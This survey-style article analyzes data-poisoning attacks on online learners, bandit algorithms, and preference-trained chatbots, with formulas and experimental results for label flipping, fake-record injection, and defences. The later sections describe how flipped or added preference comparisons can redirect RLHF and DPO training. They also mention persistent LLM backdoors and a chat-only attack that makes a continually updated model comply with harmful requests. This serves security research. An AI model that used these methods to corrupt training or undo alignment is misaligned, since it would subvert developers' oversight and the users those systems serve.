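Each false observation an attacker supplies to a Bayesian learner comparing two hypotheses multiplies the learner's odds. Suppose the learner gives odds of 99 to 1 against a viewer being a horror fan, and the attacker wants 99 to 1 in favor. The odds have to change by a factor of 99², or 9,801. If each false observation is three times as likely to come from a fan as from anyone else, it triples the odds. Eight observations multiply them by 6,561 and nine by 19,683, so the steering time is nine observations.

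The learner's initial confidence offers little protection because the steering time grows only with the logarithm of the odds. Going from a million to one against to a million to one in favor takes 26 observations. Weak evidence slows the attacker more. If each observation is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a fan, the original reversal takes 97 observations.

A long honest history can make the odds far more extreme than a million to one. If the learner starts at even odds and 1,000 honest observations each divide the odds by three, the attacker needs 2,000 false ones to make the learner equally sure of the opposite. This is the same ratio as for the averaging learner. But if a designer caps the odds at 99 to 1 so that the learner can keep up with changing tastes, nine false observations are enough, however long the history.

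### The shortest path with many weights

With several weights, sending the most extreme signal every time is no longer a complete plan, because the attacker also has to choose the direction of each push. Lessard and colleagues worked this out for the gradient learner that predicts ratings, whose update rule is

w′ = w − η(w·a − y)a

Here w is the list of weights, a the features of the item, y the rating and w·a the predicted rating. The attacker chooses both a and y, with a of length at most 1 and y between −1 and 1. The problem is nonlinear because a sets the direction of the change in w and also affects the prediction error, which in turn affects the size of that change.

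Let V(w) be the shortest time from weights w to the target. An attacker who knew V everywhere could always pick the input that makes it fall fastest, but computing V everywhere is usually intractable. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a central result of control theory, gets around this by looking only along the best path. It adds a second vector p, the co-state, which records how much V would rise if each weight rose slightly. When the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, a shortest path has to meet three conditions:

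1. The weights and the co-state follow dw/dt = (y − w·a)a and dp/dt = (p·a)a.
2. At every moment, the input makes (y − w·a)(p·a), the rate at which V changes, as small as the limits allow.
3. That smallest value is −1, meaning that the remaining time falls by one unit per unit of time.

One can find a path by guessing the starting value of p, running the equations forward, and adjusting the guess until the weights reach the target. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a path to be the fastest, so the attacker still has to compare candidates. Lessard and colleagues found two paths from (−2, 1) to (1, 0) that meet the conditions, one taking about 258 steps and the other about 326 with η = 0.01.

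The conditions simplify the attacker's task. The rate in condition 2 is linear in y, so the best rating is always at one of its limits, as in the one-number case. There is always a shortest path that stays in a single plane containing the origin, the start and the target, so the attacker can plan in two dimensions even if a learner of this type has a million weights. Some shortest paths run straight to the origin and out again, while others curve all the way and never pass through it.

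Lessard and colleagues compared the shortest sequences with two simpler strategies. A greedy attacker picks each input to get as close as possible to the target on the next step. A straight-line attacker moves directly toward the target, as far as the limits allow. These are the numbers of steps needed to reach (1, 0) with η = 0.01:

| Starting weights | Shortest | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
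| (0, 1) | 151 | 172 | 219 |
| (0, 2.5) | 153 | 166 | 241 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 259 | 305 | 310 |

Distance from the target is a poor predictor of steering time. The weights (0, 2.5) are nearly twice as far from the target as (0, 1), but steering from them takes only two more steps.

The reason is that this learner's weights are easier to shorten than to lengthen. To shorten them, the attacker shows an item that the learner rates very highly and gives it the lowest rating, which produces a large error and a large correction. To lengthen them, the attacker needs an item whose predicted rating is below its actual rating, and the actual rating can't exceed 1. When the weights are long, such an item's feature vector must be either short or nearly perpendicular to the weights, so it lengthens them only slightly. In the continuous version, the squared length grows at the rate 2(y − w·a)(w·a), which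 is at most 1/2. With η = 0.01, shortening the weights from 8 to 3 takes 81 steps, while lengthening them from 3 to 8 takes about 11,000.

This asymmetry slows the greedy attacker. It gets close to the target quickly, but it makes the weights too short and has to lengthen them again at the end. The shortest path turns the weights toward the target's direction without letting them shrink so far. The greedy attacker's disadvantage grows with the size of the weights. When Lessard and colleagues made both the start and the target of one task eight times as large, the shortest sequence grew from 148 to 346 steps, while the greedy one grew from 233 to 10,581, so a greedy attacker may take about thirty times as long as one who plans the whole sequence.

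Zhang (2021) includes these results in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, which recasts the teacher as an all-powerful attacker. Zhang concedes that this is a strong assumption and that it makes defense hopeless. The step counts are best read as minimums, because an attacker who supplies only some of the data or can't foresee the rest may not finish as fast. Even the all-powerful attacker can't simply play back a precomputed sequence, because small numerical errors accumulate and move the weights away from their planned values.

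### Learners that choose their own data

The learners above receive honest data whatever they believe, but a bandit learner gets data only about the options it picks. If an attacker makes an option look bad early on, the learner stops picking it and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can steer a learner with little total change to its rewards. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker doesn't know the options' true average rewards, but can still make two standard learners pick a chosen target option in all but a vanishing share of T rounds, while the total size of the changes grows only with log T.

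The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever the learner picks another option, the attacker lowers the reward enough to keep that option's average below the target's. A good bandit learner is designed to waste few rounds on options that look inferior, so it rarely picks them, and the attacker rarely has to act. Raising the target's rewards instead takes far more intervention, because once the attack works, the learner picks the target almost every round and the attacker has to change the reward each time.

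One of the two learners, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ√(log t / N)

where t is the current round, N is how often the learner has picked that option, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The added term is a bonus for options the learner knows little about. It grows very slowly while an option is neglected, so the learner eventually tries the option again. If the attacker keeps an option's average at least Δ below the target's, the learner picks it at most about 2 + 9σ²log T/Δ² times. With σ and Δ both equal to 0.1, that is about 64 times in a thousand rounds and 126 times in a million.

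In simulations, Jun and colleagues made UCB pick the worse of two options in all but two of ten million rounds. Without an attack, it picked that option 156 times. Most of the total change the attacker made to the rewards came near the start. They also attacked epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average reward but sometimes picks one at random. It picked the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, up from 6 without an attack.

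Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total reward manipulation needed to attack UCB to roughly √(log T) and proved that it can't be much lower. If the attacker knows T, one large reduction in reward per non-target option is enough. After a single pick, an option's exploration bonus never exceeds 3σ√(log T), so an attacker who lowers its average reward by somewhat more than that can expect the learner never to return to it. Epsilon-greedy keeps returning to every option at random, so attacking it takes total manipulation at least on the order of log T. Zuo therefore suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomized learners.

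The single hard push is often impossible in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, it would have to lower one reward by more than 5 in a run of a million rounds. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, UCB eventually picks every option at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it sees. An attacker then needs changes on the order of log T to do lasting damage, and that amount is enough.

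### Fake records instead of altered rewards

Few real attackers can intercept genuine feedback, but many can create fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add false records with valid ratings. The bonus formula again helps the attacker, because once an option's average is far enough below the target's, the time it stays unpicked grows exponentially with its number of records. For example, if 124 records keep an option unpicked for a million rounds, 186 keep it unpicked for a billion.

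The effect of fake records depends heavily on when they are added. In a test with ten films from the MovieLens ratings database, well-timed fake records made UCB pick the least popular film 99.68% of the time over a million rounds, while the same number added at random times achieved 0.02%. The successful attack added them when each competing film had only a few hundred records. A random time usually comes much later, when a popular film may have hundreds of thousands of records and its average barely moves. Zeng and colleagues also note a weakness of the attack, which is that the number of fake records needed may grow in proportion to T if unrequested honest ratings of the neglected films keep arriving at a steady rate.

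An attacker who can act only before the learner goes into service faces a different trade-off, which Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, worked out for UCB. False praise for the target fades as honest feedback about it accumulates, while false complaints about its K − 1 competitors last because the learner stops picking them. If the target's true average is well above the lowest possible reward, complaints suffice and the cost is on the order of K log T. If it is near the minimum, complaints alone can't make the competitors look sufficiently worse, and the attacker has to lift the target's average by some amount ρ that survives T rounds of honest feedback. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of fake records is then about

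Tρ + 9σ²(K−1) log T / ρ²

The first term counts the praise and the second counts the complaints. The total is smallest when two thirds of the records are praise, and it grows roughly as T^(2/3). With ten options, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the total is about 124,000 fake records, which is far more than logarithmic growth would suggest but only an eighth of the number of rounds. Zeng and colleagues used this attack to promote a film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked, and UCB picked it in every round after deployment.

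### Making reward attacks expensive

A learner can defend itself by verifying some of its rewards, for example through an audit or a secure channel. Rangi and colleagues proved that about log T verified rewards are enough to restore normal performance, however much the attacker changes the others, and that no scheme can do this with substantially fewer. The learner needs only about log T honest observations to tell which option is best, so it can verify those and then commit to its choice.

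Without verification, a designer can still bound the damage, usually measured as the learner's regret, by assuming a limit C on the attacker's total changes. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), early regret bounds multiplied C by a factor that grows with the length of the run, while the current standard is to add a separate term for C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) proves a bound of this additive kind for learners that choose among K actions and predict rewards from d features. Over T rounds, regret is at most on the order of √(dT log K) + dC, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, even if the attacker sees each choice and its true reward before acting. The learner has to know C in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker whose changes exceed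 C.

A guarantee of low regret does not by itself protect a learner from being steered. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer any learner whose average regret shrinks toward zero, even one designed for rewards set by an opponent, with changes to the rewards that become negligible per round. Such a learner does well according to the rewards it receives, which the attacker controls. The attacker must alter rewards mainly when the learner picks something other than the target, so a designer can force larger total changes by making the learner try other options more often, but that wastes rounds when nobody is attacking. Zuo later proposed a defense that responds more smoothly to rewards, but Zeng and colleagues point out that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds even without an attack.

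## What can an attacker do with limited knowledge and only some of the data?

An attacker who tampers with a stream of genuine data can't plan every step in advance, because nobody knows what the next genuine item will be.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard built their model of online poisoning around this problem. At each step a genuine item z arrives from a distribution that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker sees z and the learner's current state, and passes on an item a, which may be z itself or an altered version. The learner then updates on a. Each step costs the attacker

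λ × (how far the learner is from what the attacker wants) + (how far a departs from z)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about results compared with the cost of tampering. The attacker wants the smallest expected total, with a cost t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. Because the future is random, the solution is a policy instead of a fixed list of inputs. A policy is a rule that gives an altered item for every combination of learner state and incoming item.

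### Planning again at every step

Finding the best policy requires the distribution of genuine items, but every item that arrives is a sample from it. The planning attacker therefore repeats four steps:

1. Add the new item to a record of the genuine items so far.
2. Draw an imaginary future of h items from that record.
3. Find the alterations that would make the total cost over this future smallest.
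4. Make only the next alteration, discard the rest of the plan and start again.

Control engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars, aircraft and chemical plants. Each new plan starts from the learner's actual state, so errors in earlier plans don't accumulate as they do when an attacker plays back a precomputed sequence.

The third step requires knowing the update rule. An attacker without it can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many alterations, scores each one, and gradually adjusts its policy toward those that score better. This requires running the learner, or a good copy of it, many times.

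Zhang and colleagues also bounded what the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution. Let ε be the total absolute difference between the true probabilities and the attacker's estimates, and let C_max be the largest possible cost of one step. A policy that is optimal for the estimated distribution then costs at most

γ C_max ε / (1−γ)²

more than the truly optimal one. The bound is linear in ε, and if the items come from a finite dataset, ε shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of items seen.

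But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 it equals 9,900 C_max ε, while no policy's total cost can exceed 100 C_max, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.01. Even with only ten kinds of item, the paper's sampling result gives a useful guarantee (with 95% confidence) only after about 200,000 observations.

In experiments the attackers did much better than that. One test used a learner that sorts numbers into two groups and tracks the center of each. The genuine numbers scatter around −1 and 1, the learner's centers start at −2 and 2, and the attacker wants them at −3 and 3, so the genuine data pull the wrong way for the attacker. These were the total costs over 500 steps:

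| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Alters nothing | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimizes the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning, 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| All-knowing: sees the whole stream in advance | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future raised the planner's cost by less than 1%. This is probably because the learner moves at most 1% of the way toward each item, so its path depends almost entirely on averages over many items, which the attacker can estimate. The small steps also explain why the greedy attacker fails. A single alteration brings little immediate benefit, so the greedy attacker rarely finds a large one worth its cost. The planner makes large alterations early, despite their cost, and then needs little further alteration to hold the centers in place.

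Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten tests on real datasets, five with this kind of learner and five with logistic regression. In the seven tests where the planner could look 80 steps ahead, it matched the all-knowing attacker. In the other three, computing time limited the planner to 20 steps, and the reinforcement learner beat it. In all ten tests, the greedy attacker did only slightly better than one that altered nothing.

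These attackers still have a lot of power. They can alter any item, and they had up to 24 hours of computing time for 300 items, or nearly five minutes per item. They also see the learner's current state. An outsider attacking a commercial recommender usually can't, although Bose and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough side knowledge can infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone.

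### Where an attacked learner settles

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, derived formulas for the long-run effect of such an attack. Their model has a teacher that supplies correct labels, a student that learns from them in batches of P items, and an attacker who changes the labels on the way. The teacher stands for the honest environment. The attacker wants the student to learn a different function, the target, and replaces each correct label y with

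(1−a)y + a y*

where y* is the label the target would give. With a = 0 the label stays correct, with a = 1 it becomes the target's label, and with a larger a it overshoots. Each batch costs the attacker the mean squared gap between the student's predictions and the target's, plus Ca² times the mean squared gap between the target and the truth, with both terms halved. C is the price of tampering, and Margiotta and colleagues call 1/C the attack strength.

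They measure success by the student's distance d from the truth, scaled so that d = 0 for a student that predicts the correct labels and d = 1 for one that is as far from them as the target is. Suppose the student is linear, the batches are very large and the attacker keeps a constant. The student ends up fitting the altered labels, which lie a fraction a of the way from the truth to the target, so d = a. The attacker's cost per step is then proportional to (1−a)² + Ca², which is smallest when

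d = a = 1/(C + 1)

This changes smoothly with C, but the student's decisions don't. For the viewer who mildly likes cooking videos, the honest signals are 0.5, and the attacker's target is −0.5. The estimate settles at about 0.02 if C = 1.1 and at about −0.03 if C = 0.9. A site that recommends cooking videos whenever the estimate is positive would keep recommending them in the first case and stop in the second.

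Margiotta and colleagues proved this for classifiers when the target is the exact opposite of the truth. A linear student's accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as the attack strength passes 1, because d then passes 1/2 and every decision flips. Someone who monitors only a system's decisions may therefore see nothing wrong until the attack has almost succeeded.

### When a greedy attacker is good enough

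Margiotta and colleagues compared greedy, reinforcement-learning and all-knowing attackers with a constant attacker, which tunes a in simulation and then uses that value for every batch. The constant attacker did worst. In tests on linear regression and a simple nonlinear learner, the greedy attacker came a close second to the all-knowing one. On a small neural network, the greedy attacker again beat the constant and reinforcement-learning ones, but the all-knowing attack was too hard to compute.

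The greedy attacker in Margiotta and colleagues' model differs from the one that barely worked in the ten tests, so the two results need not conflict. Their attacker multiplies the harm at the next step by a large weight before comparing it with the penalty for tampering. In their simulations of the linear student, each step closes about 2% of the student's remaining gap, so an alteration's effect lasts about 50 steps, and the weight is 50. The attacker looks only one step ahead but counts the benefit over the whole time it lasts. Tuning the weight requires simulating the learner on past data, but after that each decision takes little computation.

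This shortcut suits an attacker who wants to keep a learner near a target for a long time. It may work less well when the route to the target matters, as the route did for the learner whose weights were easier to shorten than to lengthen.

### Small batches and partial control

The formula d = 1/(C + 1) assumes very large batches. For a greedy attacker who applies one value of a to a whole batch of P items, with normally distributed inputs, the student settles on average at

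d = 1 / (C × P/(P+2) + 1)

With C = 1, this gives 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of 10 and 0.75 for single items. Small batches help because the target and the truth disagree strongly on some items and hardly at all on others, while in this model the penalty for a given a is the same for every item. An attacker who handles one item at a time can save large alterations for the items where they have the most effect, but in a large batch one value of a has to serve all the items. If the attacker can choose a separate a for each item, d = 1/(C/3 + 1) whatever the batch size, as with single items, but this takes more computation.

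Learners that update after every click are therefore easier to attack than learners that wait for a large batch. Small batches also make the student's weights fluctuate more, so average accuracy declines steeply instead of collapsing suddenly.

Now suppose the attacker can alter only a share ρ of each batch, and takes no account of the clean items when choosing a. The formula becomes

d = 1 / (C × P/(ρP+2) + 1)

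For C = 1 this gives:

| Batch size | All labels altered | Half altered | A tenth altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

In large batches, losing access to 90% of the labels has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the price of tampering.

Under the formula, an attacker with a tenth of the labels can also push d past 1/2 if tampering is easy enough, but only if labels can take any value. In large batches d = ρa, so with ρ = 0.1 the attacker needs a = 5 to reach 1/2, which means moving each label five times the distance to the target. For the cooking viewer, that would require a signal of −4.5, but the scale stops at −1. The earlier limit of 0.35 for an attacker with a tenth of the signals therefore still holds, however easy tampering is.

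Margiotta and colleagues tested greedy attacks on four image classifiers. They trained all the weights of a logistic regression and of LeNet, a small neural network, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. They also used two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. These networks had already learned from other images, so the researchers trained only the last layer. All four classifiers settled at distances broadly similar to those given by the formula, and all lost accuracy catastrophically past a critical attack strength. Attacks moved each classifier further with batches of 1 than with batches of 10.

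The fit was worse at the extremes for the CIFAR10 networks. Their training procedure constantly shrinks the weights, so they didn't quite reach the truth without an attack or the target under the strongest attack. The image tests varied the penalty on tampering and the batch size but not the share of altered labels, and none of the learners had a defense against the attack.

### Why computational hardness is little protection

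For some learners, finding the best manipulation is provably hard even for an attacker who knows the learner's rule and both sides' payoffs. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, studied such an attacker, who plays T rounds against the entropy learner, also called multiplicative weights, and wants the largest total payoff. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, there is a small constant c such that no algorithm running in time polynomial in T can always come within cT of the best total. The proof constructs games in which a nearly optimal sequence of moves would reveal a nearly shortest tour through a set of cities, which is known to be hard to find.

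*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of learners that rarely choose actions whose past payoffs are far below another action's. The problem remained hard even when the player could randomize in every round.

A designer can't rely on these theorems for safety. They show that every efficient method fails on some games, but those games are constructed for the proofs and grow larger as T increases. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make them easier. Many ordinary interactions have structure that makes the problem easier. Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for particular kinds of auctions, contracts and persuasion, and for games with two actions per player. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the player can make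 the best reply to the learner's current mix in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this falls short of the best possible total by no more than the learner's regret, so the average shortfall per round vanishes.

The theorems also apply only to near-perfect manipulation. The tour problem in Assos and colleagues' proof is known to be hard only if the tour must be within about 0.2% of the shortest. An attacker who accepts much less than the maximum may still have an efficient method.

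An attacker also often wants to bring the learner to a chosen state rather than earn the largest payoff, and this can be as easy as it is in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game that Zhang, Du and Dong analyze. The planner with a cost of 1,265 also had no guarantee of finding the best alterations, yet its cost was within 1% of that of an attacker who knew the future.

### How far researchers have tested this on larger models

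Most of these results come from models with a handful of weights. Recent work on continual learning, in which a model trains on one task after another, goes somewhat further. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) consider an attacker who knows the current model and data and chooses each alteration accordingly. They study methods that limit how far each new task can move the weights. If the attacker shifts the data in a constant share of tasks, in some cases no such method can guarantee that the model converges to the truth, even when each shift is limited in size. This is because the learner can't tell the attacker's shifts from genuine changes in the data. A recommender has the same difficulty distinguishing a campaign of false clicks from a real change in taste.

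Hu and Duan's experiments were still modest, with 100 tasks made from small images and either one linear layer trained on top of a fixed network or a small network trained from scratch. With the fixed network, accuracy stayed stable when they poisoned 10 of the tasks, so behavior alone again gave little warning, but the attacks left clear traces in how the weights changed.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a chatbot that keeps updating its weights during a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) tested four open-weight models and found that a user with only chat access can steer those updates so that the model complies with a harmful request that a copy with frozen weights refuses.

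The other evidence on language models comes from static attackers, and it doesn't fit the small-model formulas well, because in those formulas the attacker's share of the data largely determines the outcome. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that nearly the same number of false examples was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a planted behavior that survived several later rounds of training, whatever their order. Both papers study hidden behaviors that appear only in special circumstances, so clean data may seldom correct them. An attack could be much harder to sustain if it targets a belief that honest users constantly provide evidence about.

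General damage doesn't follow the simple theory either. In the teacher-student model with large batches, altering a small share ρ of the labels moves the student by an amount proportional to ρ, so its squared error grows as ρ². *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* proves that a quadratic law holds very generally when the error depends smoothly on the share of false data and the clean model sits at a well-defined optimum. But in the paper's experiments with language models trained on partly corrupted text, the damage followed a power law with a fractional exponent that varied with model size and training length. Estimates from small, smooth models may therefore be badly wrong for large ones.

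## How many false ratings does it take to redirect a reward model or a chatbot?

To fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), a person prefers A with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the fitted probability matches the observed split, so if 80 of 100 people prefer A, its fitted lead is log(80/20), or about 1.39. A reward model computes its scores from features of the question and the answer, so training it on one comparison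 also changes the scores of similar answers.

An attacker can flip labels, so that the record shows the opposite of what someone chose, or add false comparisons. For the pair above, the attacker needs these numbers:

| Share preferring A after the attack | Labels to flip | Comparisons to add |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 20% | 60 | 300 |
| 5% | 75 | 1,500 |

Flipping a vote replaces an honest vote with a false one, but adding false comparisons leaves all 80 honest votes for A in place. Reaching an extreme target by adding comparisons therefore takes a very large number of false ones.

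The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without straying too far from a reference model, which is usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. A number β sets the penalty for straying. The chatbot's policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer, and the best policy under this penalty is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β)

When β is small, a small difference in score has a large effect on how often the chatbot gives each answer. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, β is 0.1, and 55 of 100 comparisons favor A. A's score is only 0.2 higher than B's, but the trained chatbot gives A 88% of the time. If ten of the comparisons that favor A are flipped, the split becomes 45–55 and the chatbot gives A 12% of the time.

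Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when two of those answers are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the chatbot until its probabilities fit people's choices.

### What one flipped label does

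*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works out exactly how a flipped label affects DPO in a simplified case. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a separate reward model.) The paper assumes a log-linear policy, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of the answer's features and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts.

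Take a comparison whose answers differ in their features by d = ψ(A) − ψ(B), and let m = βd·(θ − θ_ref) be the lead that the current policy implies for A. The gradient from this comparison depends on the label:

- if the label favors A, it is −βσ(−m)d
- if the label favors B, it is βσ(m)d

Because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1, flipping the label from A to B changes the gradient by exactly βd, whatever the current weights are. For example, if m = 2, the honest label pulls toward A with a strength of 0.12 and the flipped one pulls toward B with a strength of 0.88, in units of β times the length of d. If m = −2, the strengths are 0.88 and 0.12, so the total change is again 1.

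Training can settle at the attacker's target weights only if the total gradient there is zero, as in Lu and colleagues' analysis of data poisoning. If the honest data's gradient at the target is g, the attacker has to find a set of comparisons to flip whose fixed shifts add up to −g. With n comparisons there are at most 2ⁿ possible sums, and the dataset determines all of them before the attack. For instance, if every pair of answers differs in length and politeness in the same proportion, flips can't change those two weights independently, just as ratings of mixed videos couldn't separate cooking from travel.

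The attacker usually doesn't need to hit the target exactly. If the flipped ratings leave a gradient of length ε at the target, the trained weights end up within ε/c of it, where c measures how sharply the error curves upward.

Yang and colleagues assume that no feature list is longer than 1, so d is no longer than 2 and a flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

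|g| / (2β)

flips, where |g| is the length of g. We can check this on the pair from the table. Let A's single feature be 1 and B's be −1, and let β = 0.5, so that each flip shifts the gradient by 1. At the weights that predict an even split, every label pulls with a strength of 0.5. The 80 labels for A and the 20 for B leave a gradient of 40 − 10 = 30, so the attacker needs at least 30 flips, which is the number in the table. At the weights that predict 20% for A, each label for A pulls with 0.8 and each label for B with 0.2. The gradient is 64 − 4 = 60, and again the bound is exact. In realistic data the shifts point in many directions and partly cancel, so an attack takes more flips than the bound.

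Lowering β weakens each flipped label, but it weakens the honest labels by the same factor, so a developer can't expect much protection from it.

### Finding the right labels to flip

Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the attacker must either flip each label or leave it unchanged. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction for a reward model with fixed features, letting the attacker change the probability of each label by any amount. Finding the minimum-cost attack is then a convex problem, and if the cost is the total amount of flipping, it is a linear program that standard software can solve.

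The relaxed answer is also close to a real attack when there are many more comparisons than features. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution with no more partly flipped labels than there are features. With 768 features and 20,000 comparisons, at least 19,232 labels in that solution are either flipped completely or left alone. The attacker can round the partly flipped labels and miss the target only slightly.

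Kusaka and colleagues also show how to carry out an existing attack with fewer flipped labels. Flips affect the reward model only through the sum of their feature differences. Suppose an attacker plans to flip ten labels in which people chose the longer answer and six in which they chose the shorter one, and the pairs are otherwise alike. The six cancel out six of the ten, so flipping only the other four has the same effect as flipping all sixteen. In their experiments, removing redundant flips this way reduced the total most when comparisons far outnumbered features, as they usually do for chatbots.

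A developer can sometimes prove that no K flips will reach a target. Let B be the largest shift that any one flip causes, and let μ be the greatest similarity between the directions of two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. Yang and colleagues prove that K shifts can add up to a length of at most

B√(K + μK(K−1))

so K flips can't cancel a gradient longer than this. They measured μ on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In a random subset it was 0.807, which means that ten flips can cancel a gradient of at most 9.1B. In a subset that they selected for dissimilar comparisons it was 0.263, and ten flips can cancel at most 5.8B. Varied comparisons thus make a developer's guarantee stronger. The guarantee covers one target at a time, however, and a developer may not know which target an attacker has in mind. A different approach is to change the training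 method so that it tolerates a limited number of flips, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes.

Yang and colleagues tested two attack algorithms on the same dataset, using features from a small frozen language model. They picked seven of 50 comparisons at random, calculated the target that flipping those seven would produce, and gave the algorithms only the target. Both found all seven. The slower one took about 0.7 seconds, and the faster one, which repeatedly picks the comparison that best matches the remaining gradient, took about a seventh of a millisecond. Worst-case hardness did not prevent these attacks from succeeding, just as it did not prevent the planning attacks in the streaming experiments.

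But these attacks were possible by construction, and seven flips in 50 is 14% of the data. They don't show how many flips an attacker would need for a target chosen for some purpose. In larger tests with ten planted flips among 401 comparisons, the retrained policy was nearly the same even when the algorithm picked some wrong labels. An attacker may not need the exact set, or ten flips may do little in a dataset this size. The features were also longer than the theory assumes. With β = 1, the largest shift was about 3.47 instead of 2, so a developer using the simple bound on these data would overestimate the number of flips needed.

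In linear models, flipping a rating shifts the gradient by a constant amount. When training adjusts a whole neural network, the shift still has an exact formula, but it changes with the weights. Canceling the gradient at the target then makes the target a point where training could stop, but training may still end up somewhere else. In the two-stage procedure, a reward model with fixed features has the same constant shift as DPO (without the factor β), but the effect on the chatbot also depends on the second stage.

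### Adding comparisons

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies an attacker who adds comparisons but leaves the honest ones unchanged. The paper assumes the attacker knows the honest data and the training method, and can write a pair of answers with any feature difference. The last assumption is strong, because nobody can write text to match an arbitrary point in a model's feature space.

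Fitting a reward model is logistic regression on feature differences, so the ceiling of about 0.28 on a false item's pull applies here too. An attacker may therefore gain little from being free to design the pairs. In the 80–20 example, an attacker who can invent any pair needs 299 comparisons to reach 20%, while one who can only add votes on the original pair needs 300.

Let n be the number of honest comparisons, |ω| the length of the target weights, and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. For conversations of a single question and answer, Nika and colleagues prove that an attacker never needs more than about

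(λ|ω|² + 2n|ω|) / 0.28

added comparisons to bring a reward model to its target. If λ and |ω| are both 1, four comparisons are enough when there are no honest data. With 10,000 honest comparisons, the formula gives about 72,000.

This result is an upper limit, so it can't show on its own that the attacker has to add a number of comparisons proportional to the honest dataset, as Yang and colleagues claim. The attacker needs to add none if the honest data already lead to the target. When the honest data oppose the target, however, the number needed does grow in proportion to the dataset. For example, if 1,000 comparisons are split 80–20, reducing the 80% share to 20% takes adding 3,000 comparisons or flipping 600 existing ones.

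For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which grows with the square of the distance between the target weights and the reference weights. They conclude that the farther the target is from the reference model, the harder DPO is to redirect compared with RLHF. This conclusion is less useful for large datasets, because the formula for the lower limit subtracts n. With 10,000 honest comparisons and λ = 1, the limit is above zero only if the distance is more than about 53. With features of length at most 1, a distance that large can multiply the odds between two answers by e^100. Nika and colleagues consider the distance requirement mild because attackers' targets usually differ a lot from the reference model, but few attackers want a change that extreme.

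Yang and colleagues give a number of flips below which the attack must fail, while the formula for reward models gives a number of additions that is always enough, so comparing the two can't show that flipping takes fewer false ratings by some fixed factor. The attackers also have different powers. An attacker who can only flip labels has to work with existing pairs and may be unable to reach a target even by flipping all of them. With unlimited added pairs of any design, an attacker can reach every target the model can represent, but each addition has less effect as the target becomes more extreme, whereas a flip always has the same effect.

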